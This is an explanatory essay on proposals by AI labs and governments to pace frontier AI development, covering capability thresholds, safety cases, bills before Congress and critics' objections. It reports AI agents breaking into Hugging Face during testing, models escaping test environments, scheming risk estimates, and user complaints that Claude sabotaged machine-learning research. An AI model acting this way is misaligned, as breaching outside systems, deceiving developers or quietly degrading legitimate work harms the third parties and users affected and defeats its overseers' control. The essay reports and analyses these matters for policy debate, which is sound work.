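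The memo's two principles are that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people themselves become more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

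Under the second principle, a company that had lost its inability argument at one level could not move to the next until it had shown that its safeguards worked. The first principle is more demanding. Altman and Brockman reason that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. A developer therefore could not pass the limit just by arguing that its model was trustworthy.

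The memo suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed as a common measure eight days earlier. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text after pretraining, the first main stage of training. The model's loss L is the average of −ln(p) over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to each fragment that came next. Perplexity is e^L, and lower is better. OpenAI measures it on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which is a perplexity of about 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of about 2.1. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

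### Agreeing on a trigger, a duration and a restart

The main objection is that the companies have agreed on a direction without agreeing on what would start a pause, how long it would last or what would end it. Without such terms, a company can say that it is pacing itself while doing whatever it had already planned. When Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay, he said that the direction was correct but "the details need working through". Berkowitz wondered whether the companies even agree on what "slow" means. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on OpenAI's memo, calls the memo a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

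The problem predates the companies' proposals. Alaga and Schuett called the danger threshold one of the most important and difficult parts of their scheme, and left it for others to define. They also did not define the threshold for restarting, and they expected that without binding commitments, the other developers would want to resume before the developer whose model had failed.

Supporters of joint restraint can reply that they never claimed to have worked out its terms. "Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which would be unnecessary if those tools already existed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI "above a specified capability level", and a group can accept that definition before it chooses the level. Amodei puts the evaluators first because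 a limit is of little use until someone can check whether developers are following it.

The companies have also begun to propose terms, but they disagree about the trigger. On 4 December the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied to Pachocki that the companies' losses are not comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code, and that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. As evidence he cited two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which share a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. An outside evaluator could make the losses comparable by testing every model on the same secret text. This would not address Kaplan's second objection, because perplexity measured after pretraining cannot reflect what a model learns later. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near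 and AI labs need shared limits* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 7 December Altman was calling for common limits on how fast AI improves itself. Such limits would differ from a ceiling on capability.

The most definite proposal for how long restraint should last is Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to make future models more capable. Outsiders with enough access could easily check that a company had waited, but the 14 days could end before anyone has established that the model is safe. OpenAI's condition for going further is tied to safety, but someone has to judge whether a company's safeguards are sufficient, and the memo names no outside verifier.

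## The case that a shared loss lowers safety standards

Nobody has settled who decides whether a company's safeguards are sufficient, and some researchers expect companies to exploit this. They think a developer that can no longer argue that its models lack dangerous capabilities, and cannot yet argue convincingly that its safeguards are sufficient, will accept a weaker safety argument and carry on.

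### Greenblatt's forecast

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a detailed version of this prediction in early 2025. He asked whether companies would produce "high-assurance" safety cases for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. As a standard, he suggested a chance below 0.25% that a company would ever cause an existential catastrophe. He put the odds of companies meeting that standard at under 20% if such AI arrived within four years. He also thought that no company was likely to hold back on its own because it lacked such a case.

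One obstacle is that a company would have to stop the most capable states from stealing its model's weights, even if they made the theft a top priority. Greenblatt thought no company was likely to manage that in four years.

Another is scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing its own. Even if the evidence were very favourable, which he thought about 15% likely, he would still put the chance of scheming at around 3%. The company would then have to cut the risk about twelvefold further. Restricting what the model can do might cut it tenfold, but he saw perhaps a 40% chance that this would be infeasible for a company trying to stay competitive. Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety work, and on optimistic assumptions he estimated that they would add six years of research. However, five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need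 their own safety cases.

A company that insisted on high assurance would therefore have to stop for years, and Greenblatt expected this to end its time as a frontier developer. In many circumstances, he would still prefer that a company notably more responsible than its rivals keep going, because it could use its models to reduce the danger from theirs. But he expected the leaders of less responsible companies to see their own companies the same way.

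These figures are one researcher's estimates, and the 0.25% standard was stricter than anything the companies had promised. A looser standard would be easier to meet, but Greenblatt doubted that companies would pause even if they thought they were creating a 5% existential risk every year. He took their lack of public interest in coordinating as evidence that they would not coordinate, but that evidence is out of date, because their leaders began calling for coordination in 2026. He also allowed that some companies would hold back if someone caught a model in the act of misbehaving, and OpenAI did pause training after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

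### How a standard falls

A developer can justify carrying on by arguing that one more unsafe model adds little risk when rivals already offer several. This argument can be sound for misuse, since a person who can get help with a weapon from one model gains little from a second, equally capable one. It fails when each model could cause a disaster on its own. Suppose five companies each run a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping control disastrously. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, and the fifth company adds 0.96 percentage points of that, almost as much as the first. Greenblatt would hold a company responsible even for a disaster that another company's AI would have caused anyway, just as he says three people who shoot someone simultaneously have all committed murder.

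Company policies show traces of this reasoning. By October 2024, Anthropic's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival was proceeding without adequate ones. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warns of a "vicious cycle" in which loosened commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further. No example has turned up of a developer publicly defending the release of a particular model on these grounds.

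There is better evidence that companies redefine thresholds as their models approach them. Google redefined its threshold for biological weapons in 2025 and Anthropic did the same for novel weapons in 2026, though both had reasonable explanations.

A company can also leave it unsettled whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at its Critical level until it could build better controls. Several outside experts believed that the Hugging Face break-in might have crossed that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed it by late July (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI did say that Astra had reached Critical, and released it within days with some limits on access. Whether that release kept the pledge depends on how good the new controls were.

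The main evidence that companies shorten their tests is a Financial Times report from April 2025. OpenAI gave testers days to evaluate its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said the tests were less thorough and had too few resources, and sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the change "reckless" and said the company should be getting more cautious, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. On OpenAI's own tests, o3 was about as capable as ChatGPT agent, which got the High label for biology three months later. So OpenAI had hurried the testing of a model that was already close to the point where the company could no longer rule out serious harm.

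The days spent on a finished model are only part of the testing, though. OpenAI says it has given outside testers early versions of its models, including versions with fewer safeguards. This gives testers more time, but the version they test is not quite the one customers get. The Financial Times figures also predate the biology announcements of summer 2025, so they are evidence that competition shortens testing, but not that a shared loss does. Some more recent changes have added time, such as OpenAI's slower release of Astra and Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait.

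A company can also keep its strongest models for internal use, where fewer people see them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for six weeks. The staff debate that Mills reported is about making this normal, with outsiders getting products for business, science and mathematics. This would protect the public from misuse of the strongest models. It would lower the standard only if companies checked internal use less strictly than release, and there is some evidence that they might. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised Anthropic for adopting a second, weaker safety framework that has no binding rules on internal deployment. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

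The Hugging Face break-in showed that a model can harm outsiders even if they have no access to it. One of the two OpenAI models involved was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own testing. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off its researchers' access.

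### What the companies' own staff say

"Pacing the Frontier", the staff statement published on 28 July 2026, is the broadest admission from inside the industry that competition makes it hard to stop. Its signers included Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, whose newsletter reproduces the full text, later counted about 1,337 (Clark, in *Import AI 467*).

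The signers wrote that AI progress could accelerate once AI automates AI research, and that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing but did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one later.

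The statement supports the prediction that standards will fall, because some of its signers are the people who would have to order a company to stop. But it describes a pressure without giving an example of anyone skipping a test or weakening a safeguard because of it. The companies also benefit from saying that none of them can stop alone, since this excuses each of them for continuing. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the text is partly a company position as well as an appeal from staff.

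Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and said the two companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety, according to Fortune (2026). That week, days after OpenAI released Astra, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted an insider's view that no lab had solved alignment.

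### The accusation against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers declare that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the Center's announcement, which added that Anthropic pitches self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

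More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). They include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Verdon probably signed for some reason other than wanting more pauses, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of whether safety standards have fallen. The February revision is better evidence, because anyone can compare the old policy with the new one.

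The statement also does not rank Anthropic below other developers. Its introduction accepts that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and singles out Anthropic because it presents itself as an AI safety company. Max Tegmark, another signer, founded the Future of Life Institute, whose *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but not to Anthropic.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement by name. Ten days after it came out, a spokesperson responded to similar criticism in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), saying that Anthropic had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

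Amodei had given a fuller defence in October, in a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz discusses. He listed steps that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially, including its support for SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, its strict biological safeguards and its delay of Mythos. He conceded some mistakes but said the change to the pause commitments was necessary for flexibility. He also argued that a company leading a race to the top has far more influence if it is at the frontier.

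These drawbacks are real, and Amodei may be right about influence. But if Anthropic can improve the industry only while it is a leading developer, it has both a safety and a commercial reason to continue development when its safety argument no longer holds. The same reasoning led Greenblatt to expect that even responsible companies would not pause.

### What rewards caution

Companies also have reasons to keep their standards up, including liability. Hiscott and Hendrycks report new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control, and a company that weakened its tests before an accident would find that decision hard to defend. A shared loss could reduce this threat because courts often compare a company's precautions with its industry's usual practice, though they can also find that a whole industry was careless.

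The need to keep staff also pushes frontier developers to maintain safety standards. They depend on researchers whom their rivals would gladly hire, and many of those researchers care about safety. Amodei published his essay on pacing four days after Coxon announced his resignation, although he gave other reasons for writing it. But this pressure has limits, and employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

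The evidence on customers is mixed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that business customers were still paying premium prices for Anthropic's models in July 2026, despite a backlash over cost and restrictions. These customers may have been paying for the models' ability and tolerating their caution. In November, users complained that Claude was sabotaging their machine learning research. One of them, Pietro Schirano, built a tool that sends such work to other models, including Astra, according to Pearl's *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades answers about AI research, but said it had limited some AI research skills when training Claude Fable 5.2. Customers can therefore respond to a precaution by taking work to a rival that offers a capable model without it.

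Developers have often added protections when they could no longer rule out a danger, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all did for biology in 2025. This is the best evidence against a general decline in safety standards. Amodei says Anthropic's biological safeguards are strong because its trials produced worrying results, and that the company has blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

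However, a company can add protections without pausing its work, and commitments to pause have not lasted as well. Anthropic weakened its pause commitments nine months after it introduced the stricter protections for Opus 4. Companies have also retreated from other costly promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but the Future of Life Institute found that all four had gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

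## The case that governments must step in

Anthropic could weaken its commitments to pause because it had written them itself. Supporters of government intervention expect companies to keep revising promises that cost them money, and they think only a law can set a limit that no developer is free to drop. Some of the companies' own leaders now agree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei asked Congress to regulate his industry. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote (quoted in VandeHei and Allen).

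### How a binding rule changes the incentives

A rule that binds every leading developer removes the penalty for stopping first, because none of them falls behind another by obeying it. A private agreement to pause does this only while no developer secretly continues.

A binding rule works only if breaking it costs more than it brings in. Suppose a company would gain $5 billion by releasing a model early, and regulators have a 50% chance of noticing. The fine would have to exceed $10 billion to make cheating unprofitable. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. An order blocking a release is more effective against a rich company because it removes the gain, although the company could still secretly break the order by using the model internally.

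In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives worsen the dangers of AI, and calls a race between a few unconstrained companies a recipe for the worst possible outcomes.

If the leading developers lose their inability arguments together, governments could also become more likely to act. While one developer can still show that its model is too weak to do serious harm, officials can hold that company up as the safe one and tell the others to copy it, but they have no such example once all the leaders have lost the argument. Members of Congress criticised the industry as a whole in late 2026. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, complained that the companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety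 Legislation*, 2026). However, her complaint was about such incidents, not about thresholds that companies could no longer rule out.

A shared loss may help a law to pass, but it could also make a government hesitate to enforce it. If only one company's model fails a test, a regulator can block it and customers can switch to a rival. If every leading model fails, blocking them takes the best AI away from all the businesses that depend on it. The companies can also argue that a standard nobody meets is unreasonable, which is harder to do when one of them has met it.

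### What Amodei asks of Congress

In 2023 and 2024, Amodei thought that nobody understood the risks well enough to write good rules. Anthropic later supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests, and by June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding regulation. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a system modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release that presented unacceptable risks.

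His November essay extends this from release to training and internal use. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes much of the detail. Amodei proposes five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
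3. Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the access that an employee has.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could make the wait much longer.
5. The government would stop companies from training or deploying models beyond set capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match.

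Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports the passage on liability in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei still rejects a complete pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would give up great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also believes safe development is possible.

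The fifth principle deals most directly with developers losing their safety arguments at the same time. If several developers reached the same threshold without adequate safeguards, all of them would have to stop, and none could justify continuing by pointing to the others. But someone has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He therefore expects auditors to make unprincipled judgements under great pressure to let work continue, and companies to carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". That pressure would be greatest when every leading developer was waiting for permission.

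Westover also thinks such a rule acts too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver expects. Lifland, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, prefers caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap would limit every developer without anyone having to judge a particular model, but it would also hold back harmless research.

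The waiting period in the fourth principle shares this advantage, since it applies whether or not a model fails a test. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Researchers could keep working with older models during the wait, which limits the delay. Lifland supports the waiting period but would make it longer.

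### Three bills and a simultaneous failure

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals before Congress in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills mainly deal with one company or one model at a time, so the last column of the table is an inference about what would happen if several developers failed together.

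| Bill | Who tests the models | What the government could do | Likely result if several developers fail at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal use or release | Set binding safety standards, block releases and limit the growth of capabilities | The regulator could block each model and also put all the companies under similar limits |
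| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that a model needs before release | None of the failed models would reach the market, but the companies might keep using them internally |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | The regulator would have to decide case by case, with no fixed standard to apply to everyone |

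The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a joint pause imposed by law. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or what companies put into development. The center could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If several developers lost their safety arguments before then, the government would have little besides the emergency halting orders that the Commerce Secretary could issue almost from the start. Jacobs described this power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A developer that has lost an inability argument often doesn't know whether its model is that dangerous. If three companies each reported that they could not rule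 out their models giving meaningful help with biological weapons, none would have shown an immediate danger, and the emergency power might not apply.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a related criticism of the SAFE AI outline and of proposals in California. Even with a law authorising a shutdown, officials need to know what evidence triggers it and who has the authority to act, and someone must have tested the procedure. The same questions apply to a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative, sponsored in July. It would require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

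Under the MONITOR Act, the companies would at least be equal in the market, because each would need approval to release a model. But a developer that could not sell its newest model might put even more effort into using it for research. The regulator is more open to challenge under the FRONTIER Act because, without a binding standard, each blocked company could ask why officials had treated its model more harshly than a rival's.

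A ban would avoid these comparisons. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building new AI data centres, which would limit every developer's future computing power regardless of how its models did in tests. But it would leave existing data centres running, so a company whose model had failed could keep training there.

### What governments can already do

The European Union has the broadest binding law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. The maximum fine for a company with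 $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion, far more than California can impose but less than the gain in the earlier example. The duties apply to models that companies place on the European market, so they are a weaker check on a model that an American company keeps for its own research.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Officials can learn through such laws that several developers have lost their safety arguments, but disclosure alone does not stop any of them. In November 2026 California published recommendations that would add baseline safety standards set by the state.

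The US government has also acted against particular models. Parekh, an investor writing at second hand, describes a twenty-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 and later restrictions on OpenAI's, but the account is too brief to support conclusions about the government's legal powers or reasons. But Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

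If Parekh's account is right, the government can remove a model from sale far faster than Congress can pass a law. It also dealt with the two companies one after the other. Unlike a common rule, this lets a company whose models are still on sale win customers from one whose models are not.

### Slow laws, scarce experts and political pressure

Amodei himself compares governments to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Even a bill that passed immediately could come too late. The UK AI Security Institute found that AI ability in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, it would grow nearly fivefold during the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay.

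The politics are changing, though. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and Hashim and colleagues cite a poll that found voters want the next president to back a slowdown in AI. They also consider it a remarkable shift that none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, is not formally on the revised bill. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, so a stricter bill may be less likely to become law. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

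Regulators would also need people who understand the models. Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, and his embedded evaluators would supply some of it. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would save the government from doing all the testing itself, but outside testers may not be independent of the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they choose. The SAFE AI Act avoids this by using government evaluators, but the government would have to compete with the companies to hire them.

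A simultaneous failure would strain these experts the most, because they would have to examine several models and their repairs at once. Whichever company they reviewed first could restart before its rivals. A regulator could prevent that head start by withholding all approvals until it finished every review, but companies that fixed their models quickly would then have to wait for slower ones.

Officials with the power to block models could also use it to reward friends or punish critics. In his June proposal, Amodei limits the power to his four dangers and calls for protection against political favouritism. In his November essay, he asks for a well-defined administrative process that would avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that any process can remove contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still give the government the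 power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

The companies can also influence the rules. David Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, but a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published in October 2026, is better evidence of such influence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Amodei asked for considerably more in his essay six weeks later. Legislators could test whether the bill or the essay reflects Anthropic's position by seeing whether its lobbyists support the power to block training.

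### Beyond the United States

A US law does not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China (reported by Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). If Lifland's estimate is right, the proposed waiting period alone would delay AI that can do most white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. That could use up from under a third to more than four-fifths of the lead if Chinese companies did not also slow down.

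The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese developers would slow down to some extent, because they would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced research to steal. Companies that depend on copying would slow down more than those that can make progress on their own. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so will probably require an international agreement. He would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed.

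Governments have made a modest start. In his essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and VandeHei and Allen report that Hassabis endorsed the idea. Many countries may sign on to such a broad principle, but it does not specify which capabilities would require a developer to stop or who would inspect developers in another country.

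## The case against a collective slowdown

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed a slower pace of AI development. Critics answered within days. Some wanted less regulation than the companies had asked for, some wanted more, and others were mainly worried about China or about a few companies controlling the technology.

### Regulatory capture

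David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks the companies want regulatory capture, meaning rules for their industry written in its own favour. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told them they are the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build it". He objected to the two things they wanted in return: relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and an approval process that would supersede product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products. He thinks liability and market pressure already discipline them.

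A company that slows down alone may fall behind, but rivals that agree to slow down together may break competition law. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that both remarks now feature in a consumers' lawsuit against the companies.

Sacks's faith in liability has some support in Europe. Constantin points out that from 9 December the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so injured people will not have to prove carelessness. But the EU also has the AI Act, which requires developers to reduce risks in advance. Liability works best when victims can trace the harm to a company that can afford to pay for it, and a biological attack that kills thousands may meet neither condition. Amodei's November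 proposals also address part of the complaint, because companies would remain liable even if they had followed the new rules.

Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have also warned repeatedly that a slowdown brokered by the leading companies could freeze their lead, according to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026). The effect depends on the slowdown's design. A limit on the rate of improvement protects the leader, because it stops challengers from improving faster than the leader does. A ceiling on capability lets challengers catch up once the leader reaches it and has to stop. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a stronger model for research is closer to a rate limit. OpenAI's "evolving limits" would let rivals catch up each time the leader reached the current limit.

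Compliance costs can protect large companies too. If audits and security cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend half. Legislators can exempt small developers, as California did by reserving the heaviest duties in SB 53 for large ones. But a growing challenger would still have to start paying at about the time it became a serious rival.

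Sacks and Gurley are technology investors with their own interests, and Anthropic has interests too, but these don't make either the investors or Amodei wrong. Gavin Baker, another investor, told his followers that Amodei was surely sincere, although the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term".

### Critics who want public rules

Some writers share Sacks's distrust of an antitrust waiver but want the government to do more. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption a "ruse", but they would still allow structured talks on safety until Washington provides real leadership.

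Karpf, who also distrusts self-regulation, observes that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Altman, by contrast, said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company (Berkowitz).

The main reply to these critics is that Congress has not yet passed such rules. If the companies are not allowed to coordinate until it does, the race will continue. Talks of the kind Hanley and Rao accept could help if the companies discuss safety methods without dividing up the market.

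### Open-weight models

Supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, object to a few companies controlling AI. Baker wrote, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence." The chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft, Jensen Huang and Satya Nadella, have embraced open-weight models, which are generally cheaper and which businesses can adapt using their own data. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to support them, since it sells chips to many of the companies that run them.

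Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, explains why Amodei's plan is a poor fit for open-weight models. The plan assumes that inspectors can look inside the developer, that the model passes tests before release, and that an owner can withdraw it if something goes wrong. Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied. Leavy fears the plan would stifle American open-weight models when Chinese ones are already ahead. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months, and he thinks its spread in developing countries gives China great leverage.

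American companies also build on Chinese models. Olson thinks China is unlikely to join a voluntary slowdown, so the US might end up restricting Chinese models, and many American businesses might revolt. Sacks had already opposed such restrictions in July, before the chief executives called for a slowdown. He said that treating Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He cited the start-ups Thinking Machines and Cursor, which had both trained models on top of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

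A slowdown could exempt models below a capability threshold, which would spare most open-weight models today. The exemption would not help for long, because open models have trailed the leading closed ones by only months. Once a developer can no longer argue that an open model is too weak to do serious harm, it cannot rely on safeguards instead and would have to argue that the benefits of publishing the model outweigh the danger.

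The fear of concentrated power is a stronger objection to a slowdown that delays only the release of the strongest models, because a few firms would keep the most capable AI for themselves. It is a weaker objection to a slowdown that also limits training and internal use, since those limits would restrict the same firms.

### Trump's refusal

President Trump rejected the companies' calls the day after they made them. He accepted some regulation in principle but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" predicting "things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said the US was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it there, because "whoever wins AI wins". In later posts he claimed that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*) and that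 a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China.

*Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) argues that Trump's position is bad politics as well as bad policy. It cites polls in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. The polls show that his position may cost him votes, but not that he is wrong about China. His administration has also been less hands-off than his posts suggest, since it has restricted particular models and told developers to hire outside safety auditors.

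### The China argument

The argument that a slowdown would help China begins with the claim that AI will bring great economic and military power, so it matters which country has the best models. The American lead is short. Chinese developers have shown no sign of wanting to slow down, and Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having the same moment of alarm. If American companies slow down, China will catch up and may pull ahead. The world would then face the same dangers from AI, with an authoritarian government in the lead.

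Anthropic has itself argued much of this case. In its scenarios for 2028, it holds that democracies must lead in AI to shape its rules and norms, and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage. In his September essay, Amodei accordingly concedes that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead.

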